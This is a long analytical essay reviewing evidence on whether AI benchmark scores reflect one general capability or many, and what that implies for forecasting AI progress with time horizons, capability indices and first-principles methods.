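If two tests correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.71 with date, their correlation after controlling for date is (0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.58. Date accounts for a good part of the agreement, but if twelve tests all correlated at 0.58, their first principal component would still explain 62% of the variance.

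Adjusting for date can't separate the deep world from the contingent one. Suppose the deep world is real, each test correlates at 0.89 with the single ability, and that ability correlates at 0.80 with date. The tests then correlate with each other at 0.89², or 0.79, and with date at 0.89 × 0.80, or 0.71. These are the same figures as before, but now the adjustment has removed part of the growth of the single ability. Because the date trend contains real progress, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) does not treat it as noise. The correlation of 0.58 that remains after the adjustment doesn't prove that the deep world is real either, because a developer with more money than its rivals could improve many separate abilities, and its models would then beat others of the same date on every test.

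### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu applied date adjustment to Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which tests every model in the same harness. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work. For example, GDPval rates models by how often judges prefer their output on professional tasks, and τ³-Banking has a model carry out multi-step banking procedures. The other eight cover scientific knowledge, coding, reasoning over long texts and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

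According to file timestamps, Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and their thresholds only 59 minutes before collecting the data. The paper calls these timestamps weaker evidence than a public registration.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variance that the benchmarks share | 74.5%: met |
| That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of its variation | 50.5%: met |
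| Date adjustment weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points: missed |
| The economic benchmarks have a factor of their own after adjustment | The standard test keeps a factor on which all four have loadings of at least 0.40 | No separate factor: missed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055: met |

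The first factor's 74.5% share of the shared variance depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, because a single factor would hold 100% by definition. Zhu extracted three, although the standard test, parallel analysis, supported only one. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if the factor is larger than one that random data of the same shape would produce. The first factor's size was 9.53, above its limit of 1.79, while the second's was 0.91, below its limit of 1.57. The share also depends on the scale of the scores, and replacing them with ranks raised it to 94.5%.

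Adjusting for date lowered the share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall that missed the threshold by a tenth of a point. The miss means little, because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which includes both no fall and a fall twice as large as the threshold. The result also depends on what counts as a model. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, as originally planned, 89 models remained and the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

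Training computation did not add to what date explained. For 58 configurations with known training computation, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and computation overlap because later models are also larger. The share is also a ratio, so it can fall less when an adjustment shrinks the other factors as well.

#### The structural and predictive tests

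In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. They don't, since parallel analysis again kept only the general factor after date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01, but so did a difficult coding benchmark (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69).

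To test whether several factors predict a model's economic scores better than one number does, Zhu predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights, and evaluated it only on configurations left out of the fitting. The plain average accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores and the three factors for 81%. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but for the fourth, τ²-Bench, the interval for the improvement included zero.

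When Zhu replaced ridge regression with tree ensembles, the three factors predicted worse than the average. They increased the mean squared error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, both much larger changes than the 0.037 reduction with ridge regression. Tree ensembles also predicted worse than ridge regression from the average alone, probably because 96 configurations are too few for them, so it is reasonable to prefer the ridge regression result. But the plan had not specified a learning method, and Zhu chose ridge regression for the headline result because it had the lowest error.

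Both results can be correct. One test detects a second factor only if it stands out from random noise in a small sample, while in the other a slight but consistent gain in prediction is enough to exclude zero. Together they suggest one dominant dimension plus some smaller structure. The smaller structure is not specific to economic work, because the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. Zhu never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once, so the inputs always included other economic benchmarks.

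### Model size

Researchers know how many parameters openly available models have, so they can adjust for size directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm and naming the shape drawn by a piece of code. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask's scores against model size and kept the residuals. Size accounted for 12% of the variation on one subtask and 52% on another.

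An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns suspected that the factor was mostly a proxy for size, so he built a model in which size affects every ability. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns credits the new model with removing the dominant factor.

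The thesis's own comparison indicates that converting the scores to log-odds, rather than correcting for size, broke up the factor. The new model does both, but a version with only the conversion gave nearly the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. All three large factors still followed size. In Zhu's data, the same kind of conversion instead raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, so a factor's share by itself is a poor measure of how general an ability is. Zhu had originally attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to correcting for size and had set the 15-point threshold on that basis, a mistake acknowledged in the later paper.

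Kearns also used models' scores on the other subtasks to predict their scores on a withheld one. For the best-scoring fifth of models, predictions from size alone had a mean squared error of 3.56. Using his statistical model's ability estimates reduced this to 1.16, and using the principal components of the other scores reduced it to 1.47. The difference between these two methods is not statistically significant. Both predicted far better than size alone, so models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from one subtask to another.

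#### General and specific abilities

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, so their results are not independent of Kearns's. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. In their preferred structure, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(*a* × general ability + *b* × benchmark-specific ability − difficulty)

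where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and *a* and *b* set how much each ability matters for that question.

This structure reproduced the correlations between questions well, but a good fit is weak evidence for it. A structure in which the six benchmarks have nothing in common predicted withheld answers almost as accurately. Flexible structures also fit well even after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so a benchmark's name is an incomplete guide to which questions belong together.

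They then estimated how each ability changes with size, while allowing for who had submitted the model and how its developers had tuned it. General ability rose by 1.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. The specific ability behind MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose by 0.52, and the other five specific abilities barely changed. To check whether a slope is stable, they calculated

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope)

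which is close to 1 if the slope hardly varies from one analysis to the next. For general ability it was 0.97. A similar index for the raw benchmark scores was only 0.53.

The specific ability measured by IFEval, a test of instruction following, did not grow with model size, but it was 1.82 higher in models whose developers had tuned them to follow instructions. The same models were 1.03 lower on the specific ability measured by MuSR, a test of informal reasoning, though that estimate was much less reliable. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the tuning may involve a trade-off. This is good evidence for the contingent world in one respect, since developers seem able to raise one ability without raising the others. The evidence is still observational, because developers decide which models to tune.

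In addition, who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in benchmark scores, more than the model's architecture and type of tuning combined. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to unrecorded differences in data, computation and training recipes. Many of the submissions are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide far less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would. Adjusting for these influences left the overall ranking similar, but only one model from the top 1% remained in that group.

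### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's claim that the general factor rose and then fell depends on separating that factor from the overall improvement in scores over time. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date. Scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems, and release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each of his five tests. Removing the trend lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten pairs of tests still correlated positively.

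The fall Krakauer found on four tests also appears on these five. The first component's share dropped from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer argues that a time trend can't explain the fall, because models released within six months of each other hardly differ in date. But his earlier period lasted about a year, in which scores on some tests rose by tens of points, so part of the 92% could come from the longer period. Models had also begun to approach the maximum score on some tests, which leaves less variation to correlate.

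The choice of benchmarks can also matter. When he added MMLU-Pro to the five tests, the first component's share fell to 62%. MMLU-Pro had a correlation of just 0.04 with the coding test HumanEval. But only nine models had scores on all six tests, compared with 19 on the original five, so either the new test or the loss of ten models could explain the drop.

The same pattern appears across studies. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance on Krakauer's five tests and 79% on Zhu's twelve, but only about half in Epoch AI's data, which included videos, computer use and a factory-building game. Zhu left out the one benchmark that uses images because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. This was statistically sensible, but it removed a test that might have weakened the general factor. Differences in the models and in how the studies handled missing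 scores also explain part of the gap between studies.

### The component on which Claude scores high

Epoch AI looked at what remained after the first component, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, on the benchmarks that contributed most to it, as one would expect of a general capability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce.

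| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Work tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
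| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level predicts. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That kind of focus should have been impossible in a strictly deep world.

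Random noise would be unlikely to sort models so neatly by developer, but the way Epoch AI filled in missing scores may have contributed to the pattern. It used scores from the five most similar models, which for a Claude model may often be other Claude models. This could make models from the same developer look more alike than their real scores show. The post calls the component "not very strong evidence" for the contingent world.

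### Leaked questions

Leaked questions could raise many scores at once, because a model trained on more recent web text has probably seen more published tests. Zhu cites a related study of AI prices in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the price index built on the scores by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Leaks may therefore distort how fast models appear to improve much more than they distort their ranking.

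This is evidence against leaks being the main cause of the general factor, but it isn't decisive. Researchers can flag only the leaks they know of, and the ranking would stay the same if all the leading developers had trained on the same leaked questions. A direct test would compare scores on each published benchmark with scores on new questions of the same kind, and none of these analyses does that.

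### What could separate the two worlds

Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks also tend to become famous when the best models fail them, so a well-known unusual test may make abilities look more separate than they are.

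ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test because its games are designed to be unfamiliar. The best score rose from below 1% to 62.7% within six months, but this could be because models' general ability became high enough for the games or because developers trained their models on similar ones.

Developers are buying large amounts of specialised training material, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have little reason to do this if general ability carried over freely. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component, but adds that the specialised training might generalise well.

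Experiments that train a model on one skill and then test it on others are more informative than a table of scores, because they change one thing at a time. In reinforcement learning experiments of this kind, training on mathematics improved some models at programming and planning, but also made some of them worse at following instructions. The gains suggest that not every ability needs separate training, and the losses suggest that there is more than one ability to improve.

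### Systems missing from the data

Every system in these studies is a language model, and Zhu limits the claims further, to the 96 configurations that had been run on all the tests. Language models work in similar ways and learn from similar text, and their developers try to improve scores on many of the same benchmarks. Any of these similarities could produce a general factor that would disappear in a more varied population of systems. Test scores were far less correlated among game-playing programs built with different techniques.

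Adjusting for date can't extend the results to other techniques either. It could remove any upward trend that Stockfish's chess rating shares with language models' coding scores, but Stockfish would still have no coding score to compare with theirs.

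## What follows for forecasting AI progress

Forecasters have to predict scores that nobody has measured, often for systems that don't exist yet. How much a result in one application helps them predict results in another depends on which of the four kinds of transfer connects the two.

System transfer needs little forecasting if the system already exists, because anyone with access can test it on the second task. Predicting whether its successors will handle as wide a range of tasks is harder. A newer model can be worse at a given task, as language models' uneven chess ratings show.

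A technique's success in one application helps predict how well engineers will do with it in another, provided the new application supplies the inputs the technique needs. AlphaZero's results in Go were a good reason to expect strong programs for other board games with exact rules, but no reason to expect one that chooses cancer treatments, because it would have no accurate simulator to learn from.

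Score correlation helps predict where a model will rank among other models, but not when scores will rise. Shared progress can help predict when, as long as the common cause continues. A forecaster in 1980 could have used expected chip prices to predict progress in both chess programs and weather forecasts. But someone who already knew the chip prices would have learned almost nothing more about progress in weather forecasts from chess ratings.

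### Predicting one score from another

Suppose a model scores *z* standard deviations above average on test A, and tests A and B have a correlation of *r*. The best guess for its score on B is *r*·*z* standard deviations above average, with a typical error of √(1 − *r*²). The 95% range extends about twice that error on either side. For a model with *z* = 2, which puts it ahead of about 98% of the others on A, the predictions are:

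| Source of the correlation | *r* | Best guess on B | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pair of tests, language models | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.1 to 2.8 |
| The same kind of pair after date adjustment (worked example) | 0.58 | 1.16 | −0.4 to 2.8 |
| Video-game tasks, programs built with different techniques | 0.106 | 0.21 | −1.7 to 2.2 |

With *r* = 0.73, the model should beat about 93% of the others on B, but it could plausibly rank anywhere from just above the middle to the very top. It has about a one-in-five chance of being at least two standard deviations ahead on B as well.

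The 0.58 suits comparisons among models of the same age, such as guessing which of this year's releases will be best at coding. For that row, *z* has to measure how far a model is ahead of its contemporaries. The 0.73 suits comparisons among models released over several years.

Both numbers describe models that already exist. The next leading model will probably score higher than all of them, so applying the formula to it means assuming that the relation between the two tests continues beyond the data.

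### Extrapolating an index

The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest one that forecasters commonly extend. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two estimates of the index's growth. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

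Epoch's fitted curves convert a forecast of the index into forecasts of benchmark scores. If the best model's index rises from 150 to 164 in a year, its expected score goes from 59% to 82% on WeirdML and from 72% to 98% on ARC-AGI. These predictions assume a typical mix of strengths. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber, and describes a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Using the overall figure for that model's mathematics would give an estimate five points too low, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

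The trend can also change. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's internal version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A forecaster who extended Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted about half of the year's actual gain. METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

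### Extrapolating software time horizons

METR's best-known measure follows one domain, mostly software, and expresses progress in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*β* log₂(*t* / *h*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^*β*. The average *β* on METR's own tasks was about 0.6, which makes that factor 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore succeed at about 35% of 200-minute tasks, and it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

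#### Other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to driving. Where a benchmark had published only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon, which can produce large errors. The results for early 2025 were:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
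| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Converted from distance between interventions | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

For driving, METR counted an hour without a driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. If failures come at a constant rate, with an average of *k* minutes between them, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is *e*^(−*t*/*k*). This chance falls to 50% at *t* = *k* ln 2, so an average of 60 minutes between failures gives a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes. The data came from Tesla owners who chose when to switch the system on, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

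Computer use had a much shorter time horizon than software, but its horizon grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which would take just under two years at four months each, in line with METR's estimate of the lag. A forecaster could therefore predict that computer use will reach software's 2025 level in 2027. METR is more cautious, because it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether they catch up or stall. The forecast also depends on the cause of the lag. In one of the two computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures that its makers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, a specific weakness that developers might fix quickly.

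Software's growth rate would be a bad guide to progress in driving. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months, as in driving, grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months, as in software, grows about 33,000-fold.

Length doesn't work as a measure of difficulty for videos, because longer videos are hardly more difficult for models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. Similarly, on a test of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

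METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes it easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning. People also tend to build benchmarks for things that models will probably learn soon. METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

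#### Extending the software trend itself

Even a forecast of software progress based on software data can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projected that models could complete hours-long software projects by 2027 or 2028. It assumed that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time, then about half an hour, would double every seven months. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% on METR's tests in early 2026. The doubling time had shortened to about four months. Over two years, task length grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

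Reasoning models probably account for some of the speed-up. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and found doubling times between 246 and 387 days, depending on the kind of task. These estimates are noisy, but all are much longer than four months. The software trend may therefore be a poor guide to domains where written reasoning helps less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether the gains from reasoning will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from.

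Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to almost any wider use of the trend. METR's tasks are automatically scored, involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes, and he concludes that we can learn almost nothing from them about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He is right that the length of a model's time horizon doesn't carry over to jobs. METR makes the same point in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire without background knowledge could do in eight hours. But rapid growth on checkable tasks is still evidence about other checkable tasks.

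Using data from inside AI companies, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the Epoch index, assuming they double with every five points, are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap may come from measuring task length by the time METR's testers take, since Naam notes that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap to three or four times. He also finds that the gap is growing.

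OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows why the answer depends on the success rate a user needs. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. If we fit METR's curve to these two groups, using three and six hours as rough midpoints, the 50% horizon rises from about 55 minutes in March to 140 in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, because success now falls more slowly with task length. Two groups of tasks are very little data for fitting a curve, but the calculation suggests that METR's rapid growth and Naam's slow growth can both be real.

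Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. All three belong to AI research, so success rates can differ widely even within one domain.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction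 is hard to grade automatically, so a trend on checkable tasks may not extend to it.

### Borrowing a growth rate

Forecasters sometimes have no trend to extend in the domain they care about and have to use one from another domain. Epoch AI openly does this in its forecasting model, the Direct Approach. The model estimates when developers will have enough computation to train AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate depends on how quickly better algorithms will reduce the computation required, which nobody can measure for systems that don't exist.

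Epoch starts from computer vision, where better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5. It multiplies that rate by a "domain transfer multiplier" for how much faster or slower algorithms for the more powerful systems might improve. The multiplier follows a lognormal distribution with parameters −0.410 and 0.488, so its median is about 0.66 and its 80% range is 0.36 to 1.24.

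The multiplier acts on an exponent, so a modest uncertainty in it becomes a large uncertainty in the forecast. At the vision rate, ten years of better algorithms give a factor of 10,000. With the median multiplier the factor is about 450, and the 80% range runs from about 26 to 91,000, before Epoch applies a limit on total algorithmic gains. The multiplier makes the assumption about transfer explicit, but its values come from an internal Epoch poll, and no measurement of transfer supports them.

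*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in mid-2026 the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind those that companies keep private in cyber capabilities. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

The gap differed even between two kinds of cyber test. On short tasks that each test one skill, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than a model that was already seven months old and had not been the best at cyber. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

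AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. The cyber figure is similar, but AISI had to measure cyber to know that. The report tracks cyber, chemistry and biology, and autonomous work separately.

### Starting from the task

None of these trends can show when AI will start to do something it can't yet do at all. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example. In 2013 a forecaster could have used the trend in speech recognition to estimate scores for 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

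Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) argues that forecasters should start from how hard a task is, judging this by how much training data exists, how difficult it is to tell good attempts from bad ones, and how much computation the human brain uses for the task. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent.

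His case against extrapolation rests mostly on failed forecasts. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out in advance. Neural networks then learned many tasks whose rules nobody had written. Economists later described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, just before it began to generate text and pictures.

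Erdil's most detailed example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models, and perhaps 23% of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6%. If automation cuts the cost of those tasks by 15%, their productivity rises by 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is about 0.8%. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for somewhat better versions of today's language models, but he thinks it leaves out the largest gains, which will come from tasks that AI can't do yet.

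Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that human brains exist. A brain runs on roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years, and developers already have enough computing power to match both figures. They also have enough training data for most tasks, but may lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find one lies somewhere between what AI research has already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a generous upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely. If total research computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of these 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

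That result depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Erdil has no data to test. He also chose his examples of failed forecasts in hindsight, and he doesn't score the other method in the same way. His main example of first-principles forecasting is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, a date that has yet to come.

The method is better at predicting the order in which AI will do well in different domains than the dates. Erdil expects AI to do well soonest where it has more data than people have and where evolution has not given people an especially efficient method. That favours scientific reasoning over handling objects. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly argues that agents' results in software are partly due to conditions that software meets and other domains meet to varying degrees.

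### Hanson and Yudkowsky

How much success in one AI application should change forecasts for others depends partly on a question that the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, debated in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected steady progress across many organisations, while Yudkowsky thought that one project might go from below human ability to far above it, perhaps within weeks.

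One disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what a capable mind consists of. Hanson thought it was a large number of specialised tools plus an enormous stock of knowledge, so success with one tool reveals little about the rest. Yudkowsky thought a few general insights into learning and planning would produce ability in many fields. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have similar designs, yet only humans build rockets. Hanson credited much of that difference to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned.

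Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to this question in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky argued that one simple method had beaten years of specialised work. Hanson replied that a tool for one class of board games was weak evidence about how many tools other tasks would need. Language models are better evidence for Yudkowsky, because one kind of network, trained mainly to predict text, replaced many separate programs. But the network had to be trained on a large part of everything people have written, which looks like the stock of knowledge Hanson thought AI would need, and developers still buy specialised training material for individual industries.

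Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether most innovations are small, as Hanson thought, or whether the last missing insight could turn a weak system into a very strong one, as Yudkowsky thought. The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily over many releases from several companies, as Hanson would expect. Progress in single domains has been much less smooth. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores leapt within six months. Because an index averages results, it can rise steadily even when individual applications improve in sudden jumps.

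Hanson expected rivals to copy or buy good ideas, which would keep any leader from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky doubted that the parts of one AI design would fit into another. On this point the evidence favours Hanson, since downloadable models trail the best private ones by only months, at least in cybersecurity.

Yudkowsky expected fast progress mainly because an AI could improve the design of AI, with each gain making the next one easier. Hanson thought that any single project would contribute little compared with the rest of the economy, which supplies its tools. METR's inquiry at Anthropic gives Yudkowsky some support. According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the company's acceleration, but METR called the figure very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano,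 who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic also told METR that they use the models mostly as assistants. Two years of progress in one year is fast, but it is far from the sudden jump that Yudkowsky described.

So far, the technique has been more general than Hanson expected, and progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. But gradual progress is not necessarily linear. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human-level ability over the past 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. If an expert answered "a tenth", for example, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. Erdil considers this a failure of extrapolation, because performance on a task can stay near zero for decades and then rise within a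 few years.

### Allowing for dormant techniques

An application may look stuck only because nobody has run an old method with enough computation, as happened with plain neural networks before graphics cards. A forecaster can look for such methods by listing those that researchers in the field gave up on. Some lacked an input that more computation cannot supply, and the forecaster can set those aside. The others need a test at several scales to measure how much each doubling of computation adds. The waiting time is then roughly

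(gap to close / gain per doubling) × time for affordable computation to double

Suppose an abandoned game-playing method is 600 rating points behind and gains 60 points per doubling of computation. It needs ten doublings, which would take 20 years if affordable computation doubles every two years. A company that spends 100 times as much gets 6.6 of those doublings at once, which cuts the wait to about seven years. Spending can change faster than chips improve, so the date may depend more on investment than on engineering. The gain per doubling may also shrink as play improves, which would lengthen the wait.

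If the tests have not been done, forecasters can at least widen the range of their forecasts. If there is a 5% chance each year that some dormant method overtakes the current one, the chance of this happening at some point in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The existing trend is still the most likely outcome in any single year. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, because people remember the methods that came back and rarely record the ones that failed again.

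### The lack of a natural unit

Forecasts of "AI capability" also have the problem that no scale of capability has a natural unit. If successive models score 140, 145, 150 and 155 on the Epoch index, progress looks steady. If time horizons double every five points, the same models might have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and progress looks like it is accelerating. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and the scores alone don't determine which spacing is right.

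Epoch describes its index as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different curve would change the distances between models. Anthropic's 1.9-times acceleration has the same weakness, because it would disappear on a scale that compressed the higher scores enough.

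Human time looks like a better unit, since it has a true zero and people know what an hour is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls this link to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart. But the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR noted in January 2026 that different conventions for measuring human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Equal increases in minutes are also not obviously equal increases in ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at just under five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. Measured in minutes, that one update was a larger gain than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

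The calculation with *r* and *z* avoids some of this because it uses only a model's position relative to others. But its unit is the standard deviation, which changes when someone adds older or weaker models to the comparison.

Some units have a clear meaning within one application. A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64% on average, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. Software has no such scale, but forecasters can still predict a specific result, such as whether OpenAI's agents will complete half of the company's inference-coding tasks by the end of 2027, up from a quarter in 2026. People can check that prediction without agreeing on how capable the agents are.

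## What follows for evaluating AI systems

A haulage firm that wants an AI system to plan its routes has to choose one from current test scores, before it can see how well the system works. Psychologists use two standards to judge whether a score supports this kind of decision. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers claim it measures, and predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict results on tasks outside the test.

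A test can predict an ability without measuring it. An employer's vocabulary test might predict which applicants will do well in accounting, because schools teach both vocabulary and arithmetic. But this link holds only for people who went to school. A program that looks words up in a stored dictionary would get full marks, and its score would predict nothing about its accounting ability.

The technique behind an AI system can change what its score measures. GPT-5 and the classical planner LAMA earned almost the same planning score, but disguising the names in the problems lowered only GPT-5's. LAMA, on the other hand, can't process a request in ordinary English. GPT-5's score partly reflects how well it uses the meanings of words, while LAMA's reflects how far its search gets in half an hour.

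### Scoring what a question demands

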